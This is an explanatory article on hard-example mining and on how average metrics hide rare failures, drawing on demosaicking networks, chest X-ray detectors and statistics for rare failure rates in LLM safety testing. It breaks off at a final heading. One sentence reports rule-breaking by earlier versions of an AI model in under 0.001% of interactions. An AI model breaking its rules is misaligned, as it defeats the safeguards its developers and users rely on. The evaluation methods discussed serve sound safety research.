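# Training AI models on rare, difficult cases that average metrics miss

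## How an average hides a rare failure

Developers usually judge a machine-learning model by an aggregate metric, a score averaged over a test set, such as the mean error of an image filter or the accuracy of a classifier. This score describes ordinary performance well, but it can miss failures on a very small share of inputs. For example, a chatbot would score 99.999% if it refused 99,999 dangerous requests and answered one.

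One remedy is to search for inputs on which the model fails and train on them. An input is a hard case for a given model if that model fails on it, or often fails, even though another model may handle it easily. Hard-example mining means running a model over many inputs and keeping those it handles worst. The test for choosing them is called the selection criterion, and the kept inputs form a targeted set. Developers can retrain the model from scratch on this set or fine-tune it, which means training the finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Engineers have used the method for camera software, medical imaging and self-driving cars, and more recently for language models.

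With language models, a rare failure may matter more than average performance. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) distinguish a system's average-case performance from its catastrophic failures, which must not happen even once. They note that these failures can go undetected because they are improbable, even if the kind of input doesn't change.

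### Dilution and insensitive metrics

The simplest way for a failure to disappear is dilution. The metric scores the bad cases as bad, but there are too few of them to move the average. Image quality gives a clean example. Engineers compare a processed image with a perfect reference by mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between corresponding pixel values, and usually convert it to a logarithmic scale, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR):

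PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(MAX² / MSE), in decibels (dB)

MAX is the largest value a pixel can take. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an MSE of 0.0001 gives 40 dB and an MSE of 0.01 gives 20 dB. A higher dB value is better, and every tenfold cut in MSE adds 10 dB.

Suppose a program processes 99.95% of image patches with an MSE of 0.0001 and the remaining 0.05% with an MSE of 0.01, a hundred times worse. The pooled error is

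0.9995 × 0.0001 + 0.0005 × 0.01 = 0.00010495

or about 39.8 dB. A program with no bad patches would score 40.0. The bad patches cost a fifth of a decibel, and a developer could win that back by trimming the error on ordinary patches by 5% and leaving every ruined patch as it was. If the developer computes PSNR patch by patch and then averages the decibels, the score comes to 39.99 dB and the failure is harder still to see.

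The 0.05% figure comes from *Deep Joint Demosaicking and Denoising* (Gharbi, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2016), which trained a network to reconstruct full-colour photographs from camera sensor data. It found moiré (false bands of colour over fine patterns) in 0.05% of 2 million patches, each 128 by 128 pixels. A 16-megapixel photograph holds nearly a thousand such patches, so a camera that failed at the same rate would produce about one ruined patch for every two photographs, and users would notice however good the average was.

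A failure can also go unnoticed because it barely changes the metric, even on the images where it occurs. PSNR is calculated from the squared error at each pixel, regardless of how the errors are arranged. In an image of a plain grey wall, shifting pixel values up or down at random by 0.02 produces faint grain, while arranging shifts of the same size into broad coloured stripes produces an obvious false pattern. Both images have an MSE of 0.0004 and a PSNR of 34 dB. Gharbi and colleagues encountered both this problem and dilution. Difficult patches were scarce, and squared error and PSNR did not identify the artefacts that people found most disturbing.

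The two problems need different fixes. If the average only dilutes the failures, a developer can find them by sorting the outputs by the existing metric. If the metric is insensitive to the failures, sorting won't find them, and someone has to supply another criterion, such as a model of human vision, a doctor's label, or a judge that reads a chatbot's answers. The choice of criterion then affects how many failures are counted. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) points out that a harm rate is never a property of the model alone, because the scoring rule defines what counts as harm, and a stricter judge will find a higher rate in the same set of answers. Medical reviewers know both problems. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a framework for assessing the harms of treatments, asks of any trial that saw no side effects how thorough its methods for detecting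 them were, and how many patients it followed and for how long.

### Why training favours the easy cases

Dilution affects training as well as testing. To train a model is to adjust its parameters so as to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are, and the loss is itself an average over the N training examples:

L = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_N) / N

Gradient descent, the standard procedure, computes, for each example, the small parameter change that would lower its loss fastest. It averages these changes, adjusts the parameters slightly in the average direction, and repeats. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples.

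In the patch example, the bad patches account for 4.8% of the loss but have a smaller share of the influence on each training step. This is because the gradient of squared error grows in proportion to the error, not its square. The typical pixel error in a bad patch is ten times that in an ordinary one, so a bad patch pushes the parameters roughly ten times as hard. Since bad patches make up only 0.05% of the data, they contribute about half a percent of the total push. Their share of computing time is smaller still, because it depends only on how many there are. Gharbi and colleagues used batches of 64 patches, so a bad patch that occurs once in 2,000 would appear about once every 31 batches. They observed that smooth patches took up most of the training time, although the network's results on them already looked identical to the originals.

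A targeted set changes the proportions. Let hard cases make up a share p of natural data and a share q of the training set, and write L_hard and L_easy for the average loss on hard and easy cases. Then

loss on natural data = p × L_hard + (1 − p) × L_easy

loss on the training set = q × L_hard + (1 − q) × L_easy

Each hard case therefore counts q/p times as much as it would in natural data, and each easy case (1 − q)/(1 − p) times as much. With p = 0.0005 and q = 0.5, a hard case counts 1,000 times as much and an easy case half as much. The bad patches now make up 99% of the loss. The model's design and the formula for the loss don't have to change. Gharbi and colleagues describe the effect of their hard-patch dataset as a reweighting of the loss.

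Giving rare examples a weight of 1,000 also multiplies the effect of any mistakes in them. Gharbi and colleagues acknowledge that the network will learn to reproduce moiré if the reference images contain it. Mining for failures can also select mislabelled inputs, because a correct output looks like a failure when the label is wrong. Finding enough bad patches is also difficult. At this rate, two million natural patches contain about 1,000 bad ones. To fill half of a two-million-patch training set, a developer must either repeat each of them a thousand times, and risk the model memorising them, or search two billion patches for a million different ones.

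### The mining loop

The search is usually a loop. The developer runs the current model over a large pool of inputs, scores each output by the selection criterion and keeps the failures. Each failure needs a correct target, such as a clean reference image or a safe answer. The developer retrains the model on the failed inputs and their targets, then tests it on cases not used in training. The developer can then repeat the loop, because the new model may fail on different inputs.

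Correct targets are easy to produce in the camera case, because engineers can start from a finished photograph and remove information from it to make the input. With text, people often have to judge the outputs. Ziegler and colleagues write that a developer might pay people to examine a few tens of thousands of outputs closely during training, but could not do the same for hundreds of millions of outputs in deployment.

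The loop goes back at least to the mid-1990s, when Sung and Poggio used it to train face detectors. They began with all their pictures of faces and a small random set of backgrounds, ran the detector, added its false alarms to the training set and trained again. Object detection needed a method like this because a detector that slides a window across an image may process 100,000 background regions for every object.

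Alternating between training and searching for hard examples was awkward with deep networks, because a network learns nothing while its developer holds it fixed to search. *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016) moved the search inside the training step. Each step passes all of the roughly 4,000 candidate regions from two images through the network, sorts them by loss, drops near-duplicates that overlap heavily, and updates the network on the 128 remaining regions with the highest loss. On PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard photograph collection with 20 object classes, the larger of the two networks tested improved from 67.2 to 69.9 in mean average precision, a detection score out of 100 averaged over the classes. Each training step took 1.00 seconds instead of 0.57.

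Training on a large batch without picking out the hard examples can capture part of the benefit of mining. Easy examples have a low loss and hence small gradients, so once a model has mastered them, training should focus on the hard cases anyway. Shrivastava and colleagues tested this by training on 2,048 regions per step without selecting hard ones, and tuned the step size to suit. With one image per step, the batch included roughly all of the candidate regions, and the score was 67.5, against 69.7 for mining. With two images, it included about half of them, and the score was 68.7, which was better than ordinary sampling but one point below mining. Easy examples did weaken the training signal, but only modestly, and hard cases in this task were far more common than one in 2,000.

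Gharbi and colleagues name a different inspiration, curriculum learning. In *Curriculum Learning*, Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009) formalised it as a sequence of reweightings of the training data, which first favour easy examples and then admit harder ones until every example counts equally. Mining also reweights the data, but in the opposite direction, and ends with a training set weighted towards examples the model fails on. Training on difficult examples can raise the error rate when they are mostly noise, as they were in a toy classification task that Bengio and colleagues ran on noisy data. A classifier trained only on examples that fell on the correct side of the ideal boundary had a lower error on new data than one trained on everything, 16.3% against 17.1%.

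### Counting failures that almost never happen

The natural way to check whether training on the hard cases worked is to compare the base rate, the share of ordinary inputs on which the failure occurs, before and after training. When the failure is rare, this requires testing a very large number of inputs.

If a failure occurs at rate r, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for r gives the 95% upper bound, the highest rate still compatible with seeing no failures. The bound is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − r) is close to −r when r is small. At 95% confidence, 300 trials without a failure put the rate below about one in 100, and it takes about 300,000 to put it below one in 100,000.

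Rates that low do occur in practice. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026) reports that one kind of rule-breaking by earlier versions of the model occurred in under 0.001% of interactions. Kaur calculates that at a true rate of one in 100,000, a test of 10,000 prompts finds no failure 90.5% of the time, and a test of 100,000 finds none 36.8% of the time. AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 adversarial prompts, can at best show that the failure rate is below one in 174. Kaur works at a security vendor's research lab, but the mathematics is simple and, as Kaur acknowledges, dates from 1983. A small test can be enough for more common failures, since 299 prompts without a failure are good evidence that the rate is below one in 100.

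Showing that a failure rate has fallen takes more trials than bounding it. To detect a halving of a 1% failure rate with 80% probability, Kaur needs about 3,700 prompts for each version of the model. The number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to the failure rate, so detecting a halving of a rate of one in 100,000 would take about 3.7 million per version. The largest of the eight test suites in Kaur's audit has 2,100 items.

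These figures also assume that the trials are independent, but test prompts often are not. People tend to write them as variations on a few templates, so a model that fails on one prompt is more likely to fail on related ones. If each template yields 25 variants and outcomes within a template have a correlation of only 0.1, then 300,000 prompts provide about as much information as 88,000 independent ones.

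A language model can also give a safe answer to a prompt on one attempt and a harmful one on the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with the majority verdict over 20 answers to the same prompt, and the two agreed only 92.5% of the time. The majority verdict can itself hide failures, since a prompt that draws one harmful answer in 20 counts as safe. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found a failure rate of about 5.5% even at temperature zero, the least random setting, and concluded that tests with one or a few samples per prompt underestimate the risk.

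Developers can try to extrapolate from the failures they see, or they can test on hard cases, where failures are common enough to count. Ziegler and colleagues propose two substitutes for the failure rate in ordinary use: the failure rate on inputs that people or programs design to cause failure, and how hard it is to find another such input. Both are practical to measure, but neither converts directly into that rate. A fall from 60% to 10% on hard cases lowers the ordinary rate in the same proportion only if those cases resemble the failures users meet. Kaur adds that without some assumption linking the test inputs to deployment, even a test with no failures places no limit on the failure rate in deployment.

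### What to ask of each case

The criterion used to select examples limits which failures the training set contains. If the same criterion also selects the test cases, any failure it does not detect will be missing from both sets.

A gain after targeted training may also come entirely from the additional data or training steps, which can improve a model by themselves. A random-selection control tests for this by repeating the same training on the same number of examples, chosen at random instead of by hardness. The baseline of Shrivastava and colleagues is close to such a control. It also updated the network on 128 regions per step, chosen largely at random, except that a quarter had to contain objects.

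Testing the model on new inputs that meet the same selection criterion as the training cases is a fair check against memorisation, but those inputs may share any peculiarity that the criterion selects for. Testing it on failures from a different source, or on attacks of a different kind, is a more demanding check of whether the gain extends beyond the training set.

Giving extra weight to hard cases may make a model worse at other cases, because it leaves less weight for them. On PASCAL VOC 2007, hard example mining raised the average score and improved 18 of the 20 object classes, with bottles rising from 37.8 to 46.5. However, aeroplanes fell from 74.6 to 71.2 and sofas from 68.7 to 66.2.

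## Camera images and the patches that produce visible artefacts

A digital camera measures only one colour at each pixel. Its sensor responds to brightness alone, so manufacturers cover it with a grid of tiny filters that let red, green or blue light through to each pixel. In the usual layout, the Bayer pattern, each two-by-two block of pixels has two green filters, one red and one blue. A finished photograph needs all three colours at every pixel, so a processing step called demosaicking estimates the missing two-thirds of the values.

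Estimating a missing value is easy in smooth areas, because it is close to the measured values around it. The simplest method, bilinear interpolation, averages the nearest measurements, which gives wrong values at edges. Suppose a white area (value 1) meets a black area (value 0) along a vertical line, and take the last column of white pixels. The sensor measured green at every other pixel in that column, and those values are correct. Each pixel in between gets the average of its four neighbours, three white and one black, which is 0.75. The green values down the edge therefore alternate between 1 and 0.75. Engineers call this pattern zippering because it looks like the teeth of a zip.

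Moiré comes from fine repeated patterns, such as cloth with alternating white and black vertical threads, each exactly one pixel wide. The Bayer pattern puts all its red filters in alternate columns and all its blue filters in the columns between them. If the white threads fall on the red columns, every red measurement is 1 and every blue measurement is 0, so the black-and-white cloth comes out orange. If the threads are slightly wider than a pixel, their alignment with the filters drifts across the picture, and broad bands of orange and blue appear on the cloth. This is aliasing, in which a pattern too fine for the sampling grid reappears as a coarser, false one.

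### A network with a good average score

Gharbi and colleagues replaced hand-designed demosaicking rules with a network that learns from examples. The network has 15 layers of small filters and about 560,000 adjustable parameters, and it is trained to minimise squared error. It can also remove sensor noise when given the noise level as an extra input.

They first trained it on two general photograph collections, with 1.3 million images from ImageNet and 1 million from MirFlickr. Its PSNR matched that of FlexISP, a 2014 method by Heide and colleagues that runs a long optimisation to fit a hand-designed model of natural images to each new photograph. On closer inspection, the network's output still had zippering on thin lines, confusion around curves and moiré in dense textures.

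More data of the same kind was unlikely to help, since the network had already trained on 2.3 million images. Gharbi and colleagues also tried two collections of raw camera files, which are closer to what a real sensor records, and saw no improvement in quality. They attributed this to a shortage of difficult cases in those collections.

When the researchers cut the network from 15 layers to 7, average accuracy hardly changed, but results on patches prone to moiré became significantly worse. Each layer widens the area of the picture that influences one output pixel, and the moiré patches benefited from the wider area. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would probably have chosen the smaller, faster network.

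### Finding luminance artefacts with a model of human vision

To collect failures, Gharbi and colleagues downloaded new photographs of at least 16 megapixels and shrank them by a factor of four to reduce any distortions left by the cameras' own demosaicking. They then discarded two of the three colour values at each pixel, ran the first network on the result and compared its output with the shrunken full-colour photograph.

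For zippering and similar faults in brightness, Gharbi and colleagues used HDR-VDP2 for the comparison, a program that Mantiuk and colleagues published in 2011. It takes an image and a reference and predicts, for each pixel, the probability that a person would notice a difference. Its model of the eye covers sensitivity to different wavelengths, adaptation to light levels, and masking, in which one pattern makes another of similar fineness harder to see. Mantiuk and colleagues calibrated the model on measurements of human contrast sensitivity. Gharbi and colleagues set it to represent a person one metre from a 30-inch screen. In their experience, PSNR and two more elaborate image metrics captured visible artefacts less convincingly than HDR-VDP2.

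The selection has three steps:

1. Run HDR-VDP2 on the network's output and the original to get a map of artefact probabilities.
2. Blur the map slightly, with a Gaussian filter of standard deviation 3, so that isolated pixels count for less.
3. Find the local peaks of the blurred map and keep a patch around each one where the probability exceeds 0.1, up to 30 patches per photograph.

This produced 2,489,180 patches from 1,393,107 photographs, or fewer than two per photograph on average. The patches covered about 3% of all pixels in the shrunken photographs, which are a quarter of the original width and height and have just under a million pixels each.

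Gharbi and colleagues report that training on these patches made the network's output drastically better. Coloured moiré remained, because HDR-VDP2 compares only brightness. If false orange and blue bands are about as bright as the grey cloth they cover, the program assigns them a low probability or none.

### Finding moiré in the frequency spectrum

The test for moiré uses the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns and gives the strength of each. Moiré adds coarse waves that the original does not contain, so their energy should be much higher in the output. Gharbi and colleagues convert both images to Lab, a colour format with one channel for lightness and two for colour, and compute, for each channel and each frequency ω,

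ρ(ω) = log[ (|F_O(ω)|² + η) / (|F_I(ω)|² + η) ], if |ω| ≤ r

F_O is the Fourier transform of the network's output, F_I is that of the original, and η is a constant that keeps the ratio finite where the original has no energy. Where output and original match, the ratio is 1 and ρ is 0. Frequencies run up to π in each direction, where a pattern alternates with every pixel. Above the cutoff r, which is 0.95π, the formula sets ρ to 1, which is too low to trigger the test. This reduces the influence of patch borders and fine noise. The test then smooths the map of ρ and flags the patch if its highest value in any channel exceeds 2. With natural logarithms, a threshold of 2 means the output has more than seven times the original's energy around some frequency.

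The Fourier test is poorly suited to detecting zippering, although in principle it could also do so because it includes lightness. The teeth along an edge alternate with every pixel, so most of their energy lies at frequency π in that direction, beyond the cutoff. The test also pools a patch of 16,384 pixels, and zippering along one thin line affects only a few of them. HDR-VDP2 is better at detecting such small artefacts because it assigns a probability to each location.

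Moiré was far rarer than the brightness faults, appearing in one patch in 2,000. The final training set had 2,590,186 patches, about 101,000 more than HDR-VDP2 had selected. If the set included all the HDR-VDP2 patches, the other 101,000 were moiré patches. They would then make up only about 4% of the set, but around 80 times their natural share. Finding that many would have meant searching some 200 million patches.

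Both criteria measure how far the network's output differs from the original photograph, so both depend on the original being clean. If the original already contains moiré from its own camera and the network reproduces the same bands, ρ stays near 0 and the patch passes. Shrinking the photograph removes fine distortions but can leave broad bands. Gharbi and colleagues note that screening out such images would require a detector that works without a reference.

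### Results on ordinary and difficult images

Gharbi and colleagues trained on the hard patches in two ways, by fine-tuning the first network and by training a new one from scratch. Both worked equally well, and the reported results are for the network trained from scratch, which learned from hard patches alone. Training took two to three weeks on one graphics card. PSNR was competitive after a day, but the images kept improving.

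They compared 18 methods on four sets of noise-free images. Kodak and McMaster are standard collections. The other two contain 1,000 hard patches each, which the network had not trained on: HDR-VDP2 selected the set labelled "vdp" and the Fourier test the set labelled "moiré". Five of the methods show the pattern (PSNR in dB):

| Method | Kodak | McMaster | vdp | moiré |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear interpolation | 32.9 | 32.5 | 25.2 | 27.6 |
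| Adobe Camera Raw 9 | 33.9 | 32.2 | 27.8 | 29.8 |
| Getreuer's 2011 method | 38.1 | 36.1 | 30.8 | 32.5 |
| FlexISP | 40.0 | 38.6 | 27.1 | 34.9 |
| Network trained on hard patches | 41.2 | 39.5 | 34.3 | 37.0 |

FlexISP was second best on Kodak but second worst on the vdp set, where only bilinear interpolation scored lower. Someone choosing a method by its Kodak score would not have known this. The new network led on all four sets, and its lead was largest on the hard ones. It was 1.2 dB ahead of the next best method on Kodak, with about a quarter less squared error, and 3.5 dB ahead on the vdp set, with less than half the squared error.

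The network's lead was less consistent on photographs from a different source. On a Microsoft collection of raw images, it scored 41.6 dB without noise, against 40.9 dB for the best earlier method, by Klatzer and colleagues. With noise, it fell behind, scoring 38.4 dB against 38.8 dB. The network had trained on processed photographs, whereas Klatzer and colleagues had designed their method for raw data.

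Training on the hard patches does not slow the network at run time, because it changes only the values of the parameters. The network took about 3 seconds per megapixel on a desktop processor, and FlexISP took about half an hour.

### How much the hard patches contributed

The table compares methods that differ in design as well as training data, so it cannot show how much of the new network's lead came from the hard patches. The paper's evidence for their effect is a figure with a few image details, in which the same network leaves obvious artefacts after ordinary training and few after training on hard patches. The examples are persuasive, but the reader cannot tell how typical they are. The paper gives no score for the network with ordinary training on either hard test set.

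Such a score would also have exaggerated the benefit. Gharbi and colleagues mined the test patches the same way as the training patches, by looking for places where the first network failed, so that network is bound to do badly on them. A new network that simply failed in different places would look like an improvement.

An outside comparison in *A Study of Two CNN Demosaicking Algorithms* (Ehret and Facciolo, 2019) gives some support. It tested the hard-patch network against a network by Tan and colleagues that was trained on 4,644 ordinary images. Average PSNR over three image collections was almost identical, at 38.54 dB for the hard-patch network and 38.56 dB for the other, but the pictures differed more. On a photograph of window shutters, both networks produced moiré, but the hard-patch network produced less, and on the most difficult example, only its output looked good. This is what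 one would expect if training on hard patches had removed faults that barely affect PSNR. However, the networks also have different designs, and the visual judgement again rests on a few pictures.

*Learning to Sample the Most Useful Training Patches from Images* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports results for the same 2016 network design trained on either Vimeo-90k, a collection of ordinary video frames, or the 2016 set of hard patches. On the hard moiré test images, the network scored 31.38 dB after training on video frames and 37.0 dB after training on hard patches. The 5.6 dB gap means the squared error was between three and four times larger after training on video frames.

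This is the best numerical evidence that the choice of training data mattered, but the two datasets differed in more than hardness. The hard set has nearly six times as many pixels. It also comes from the same kind of source as the test images, large photographs from the web, whereas the video frames measure only 448 by 256 pixels. The 37.0 dB figure is identical to the one in the 2016 paper, so it may not come from a new training run. A random-selection control would need the same number of ordinary patches from the same web photographs.

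### Letting a second network choose the patches

Sun and colleagues wanted the benefit of hard patches without collecting a special dataset. They first tried a simple form of mining on the video frames, in which they trained the network on everything and then continued training only on patches whose PSNR was below a threshold. The best threshold, 40 dB, raised the score on ordinary frames from 44.20 to 44.49 and on the moiré images from 31.38 to 31.87. Some of this small gain may come from longer training, because the mined version had 100 additional passes through the data and their settings suggest that the baseline had only 50 in total.

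They saw two weaknesses in a fixed threshold. The network improves as it trains, so a threshold that suits it at the start no longer does later. And some patches with a low PSNR contain too little context to teach the network anything useful. Their alternative, PatchNet, is a second network that looks at the output of the first and gives each patch of 64 by 64 pixels a weight t between 0 and 1. A steep function pushes most weights towards one end or the other. With N patches in an image, the loss for patch p becomes

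(N / Σt) × t_p × ℓ_p

where ℓ_p is its ordinary loss and Σt is the sum of the weights. The factor N/Σt keeps the total loss on its original scale. Both networks train together, and the developer discards PatchNet afterwards.

PatchNet raised the score on ordinary frames from 44.20 to 45.09 dB and on the moiré images from 31.38 to 33.73 dB. The training images were the same, so a different source of data cannot explain the improvement. The 2.35 dB gain on the moiré images closed a little over two-fifths of the gap to the network trained on the 2016 hard set. Reweighting can only emphasise difficult patches already in the collection, and video frames may contain few patterns like those in the moiré images.

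It is less clear why PatchNet chooses the patches it does. Summed over an image, its loss is N times a weighted average of the patch losses. The easiest way to reduce that average is to move weight to the easy patches, where the loss is already low. Yet in the examples that Sun and colleagues show, PatchNet keeps edges, grids and stripes and drops smooth areas, which the formula does not explain. They did not compare PatchNet with a random choice of the same number of patches.

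PatchNet helped less when Sun and colleagues added noise to the images, improving the 2016 network by only 0.09 to 0.16 dB on the moiré set. Their explanation is that noise makes nearly every patch difficult, so a random sample already contains plenty of hard cases and mining adds less than it does when they are rare.

In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the network's score on ordinary video frames rose slightly after it continued training on hard patches alone. Most patches in those frames are easy for the network, so the average does not show the harm to easy patches that Sun and colleagues warn this training will cause. The average could still hide a small loss on the easiest patches, but that loss would be hard to see in a picture because those patches are already close to perfect.

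### Phone sensors and multispectral cameras

Many phones now use a Quad Bayer sensor, in which each colour filter covers a block of two by two pixels instead of a single pixel. In dim light the phone can merge each block into one large pixel. To get a full-resolution picture, its software has to rearrange the measurements into the ordinary Bayer pattern, which is called remosaicing. Zeng, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Inheriting Bayer's Legacy*, trained a network for this on 210 photographs and then fine-tuned it on 2,000 hard patches selected with HDR-VDP2 and the Fourier test.

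They tested two versions of the network, one that removes noise before rearranging the pixels and one that removes it afterwards, on 30 standard photographs not chosen for difficulty. Without noise, fine-tuning on hard patches raised the first version from 38.35 to 39.95 dB and the second from 39.21 to 40.15 dB. At the highest noise level, the gains were only 0.07 and 0.15 dB, consistent with Sun and colleagues' findings. A small set of hard patches, equal to about 7% of the original training pixels, therefore improved results on ordinary photographs as well.

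Zeng and colleagues did not fine-tune on 2,000 random patches for comparison. With only 210 photographs in the original training set, a little more training of any kind might have helped. Both selection tests also need a colour picture, but the remosaicing network produces only a Bayer mosaic, so they used the 2016 demosaicking network to convert the mosaic to colour. If the demosaicking network added an artefact of its own, the patch would count as a failure of the remosaicing network.

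The missing control appears in work on multispectral cameras, which record 16 or 25 bands of light instead of three colours and can help to identify materials. With 16 bands, each pixel measures one value and the software has to estimate the other 15. In *Generative Model-Assisted Demosaicing for Cross-multispectral Cameras*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2025) also had no real target images, because a real camera of this type doesn't provide a complete image. They first trained a network on simulated data. They then used a slower program, which fits a separate network to each image, to generate a plausible full image from each real measurement. They removed values from that image to create an input with a matching target for fine-tuning.

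To find hard patches, they compare the Fourier transforms of two versions of a patch, band by band. The method resembles the 2016 moiré test, but it takes the absolute difference between the logarithms, so that lost detail counts as well as added patterns. It also flags a patch only if many frequencies exceed the threshold, whereas the 2016 test needed a single peak.

Luo and colleagues fine-tuned two networks, MCAN+ and MambaIR, on three selections of patches and tested them on images with known correct values (PSNR in dB):

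| Patches used for fine-tuning | MCAN+ | MambaIR |
|---|---|---|
| Random, equal in number to the hard patches | 45.11 | 45.56 |
| All | 45.47 | 45.74 |
| Hard only | 46.15 | 46.52 |

Training on the hard patches beat training on an equal number of random ones by about 1 dB, or roughly a fifth less squared error. More data or training steps cannot explain this gain. The hard patches also did better than the full set, which contains them, so the easy patches were diluting the training signal. The ranking is the same for both networks, and also when measured by the error in the recovered spectra.

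The test set has only ten images, however, and Luo and colleagues do not report how much the results vary between training runs. Their tables also give two different PSNRs for the hard-patch MambaIR model, and the one listed beside its spectral error is about 0.7 dB lower than the one above. The experiment supports selecting patches by hardness, but someone should repeat it on a larger scale.

### High error or rich texture

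A network's own error may not be the best way to choose training patches, even though it is the most obvious measure of hardness. *Training Patch Analysis and Mining Skills for Image Restoration Deep Neural Networks* (Soh and Cho, 2022) examines this for super-resolution, the task of enlarging an image while restoring its detail. Soh and Cho cut high-quality photographs into 151,300 patches and ranked them in several ways. One ranking used the squared error of a trained network, which is standard hard-example mining. Another used the average gradient, a measure of how sharply brightness changes from pixel to pixel, which requires no network.

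They then trained a new network on the top 10,000 to 50,000 patches from each ranking and tested it on photographs of city buildings. Choosing by gradient gave slightly better results every time. With 10,000 patches, the network scored 30.90 dB when they chose by gradient and 30.76 dB when they chose by error. With 50,000 patches plus flipped and rotated copies, the scores were 32.07 dB and 32.03 dB.

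Soh and Cho conclude that hard examples and restoration performance are unrelated. They suggest that mining suits classification because hard examples there lie near the boundary between classes, whereas restoration has no such boundary and gains more from a wide range of examples. Their data support only the narrower conclusion that ranking patches by error has no advantage over a simple measure of texture. Patches with strong gradients are mostly edges and textures, where restoration networks also tend to fail, so ranking by gradient and ranking by error probably select many of the same patches. The experiment does not show whether an ordinary mixture of patches would do as well.

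Soh and Cho's other results favour selection. With flipped and rotated copies, the network did best when trained on 70,000 to 100,000 of the patches and slightly worse when trained on all of them. They therefore recommend discarding roughly the half of the patches with the weakest gradients. On the building photographs, this raised a standard network's score from 31.95 to 32.17 dB, about the same gain as other researchers had got by redesigning the network. For noise removal, choosing patches by gradient also gave better results than choosing them at random.

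Their error ranking and final scores both use squared error, whereas the 2016 criteria are meant to find faults that squared error misses. A patch with strong texture is a likely place for moiré, but its gradient doesn't show whether the network produces any.

### Difficult images from another source

In *Frequency Enhancement for Image Demosaicking*, Liu, Yang and Chen (2025) created difficult test images instead of mining them. They drew dense curves and nested polygons in three dimensions, coloured them and changed the viewing angle until the pattern was prone to artefacts. The resulting set, LineSet37, has 37 images of 128 by 128 pixels.

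On these images, the 2016 network lost its advantage over FlexISP when there was no noise, scoring 24.20 dB to FlexISP's 25.79. With heavy noise, it was slightly ahead. On the moiré test images in the same study, it scored 35.08 dB to FlexISP's 32.07. FlexISP was not running at its best, since Liu and colleagues measured 35.3 dB for it on Kodak, where the 2016 paper reports 40.0. The hard-patch training had helped with difficult textures in photographs, but the benefit did not carry over fully to artificial line drawings. These drawings are an extreme test because their lines are often a single pixel wide, so the mosaic sometimes lacks the information needed to recover the colours.

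Liu and colleagues created LineSet37 to show the strengths of their own network, which tackles aliasing through its design. The raw mosaic contains brightness measurements at every pixel, so it records patterns too fine for any single colour channel. Their network compares the frequencies in its working image with those in the mosaic and suppresses any that appear false. They trained it on 3,450 high-quality photographs without mining hard patches. A large version scored 32.52 dB on LineSet37, more than 8 dB above the 2016 network.

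Their network also had the higher PSNR on the moiré test images, at 37.82 dB against 35.08 for the 2016 network. But the 2016 network, which was trained on hard patches for this kind of image, did better on LPIPS, a measure of visible difference on which lower is better. It scored 0.018, against 0.023 for the network that came nine years later.

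## Chest X-rays and rare subgroups inside a class

The camera engineers could use a program to find bad patches because they had an original photograph to compare with the network's output. A chest X-ray usually comes with only a coarse label, such as "collapsed lung" or "no collapsed lung". A program can count how often a model disagrees with that label, but patients with the same label may look different on the X-ray and face very different risks. Doctors are needed to judge which differences matter, so the selection criterion here is expert knowledge.

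In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call the problem hidden stratification. A class contains unlabelled subgroups, and the model does badly on a small one while its overall score stays high because the other subgroups are larger. The developer cannot calculate a separate score for the small subgroup without knowing which images belong to it.

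### A collapsed-lung detector and the chest drain

A pneumothorax is a lung collapse that happens when air gets into the space between the lung and the chest wall. The common treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The edge of a collapsed lung can be a faint line on an X-ray, but the tube is easy to see.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a public copy of a well-known detector, using a dataset of chest X-rays labelled for 14 conditions. It contained 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. A radiologist looked for patterns in the detector's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. Oakden-Rayner, who is also a radiologist, then labelled the test images by whether they showed a drain. Drains appeared in 80% of the collapsed lung cases in the test set.

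The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that the detector gives a higher score to a random X-ray with the condition than to a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. The detector's AUC was 0.87 for collapsed lungs overall, 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without. It therefore ranked such pairs wrongly 6% of the time for treated patients and 23% of the time for untreated ones. The share of its alarms that were correct was 90% with a drain and 60% without.

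The three AUCs are slightly inconsistent. If all three were calculated using the same X-rays of patients without the condition, the overall AUC would be the average of the two subgroup AUCs weighted by subgroup size, which is 0.91. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, but the discrepancy does not affect the gap between the subgroups.

The untreated patients matter most because they are the ones a detector could help. An untreated collapsed lung can kill, while a patient with a drain has already been diagnosed and treated and is usually out of danger. A hospital using the detector to find cases its doctors had not yet noticed would be using it almost entirely on people without drains, so 0.77 would be a better guide to its performance than 0.87. Doctors insert the drain after the diagnosis, so a model that learns to look for drains will score well on old records but fail on new patients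 who don't have one yet.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term error auditing for looking through a model's mistakes. It works only if the auditor spots the pattern, and a very rare subgroup may produce too few mistakes to form one. Experts can instead list the important subgroups in advance and label them in the test set. The researchers did this for a hip-fracture detector with an AUC of 0.994. It caught 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, of which the test set had 38. Labeling subgroups this way is slow and misses any that the experts don't think of.

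They also tried a clustering program, which grouped the collapsed-lung images by the network's internal features without using drain labels. In the cluster with many errors, 17% of the images showed a drain, compared with 84% in the cluster with few errors. A radiologist who looked at both clusters would probably have noticed the difference. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, the same program did not separate the subgroups that experts had labelled.

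### Training for the worst group

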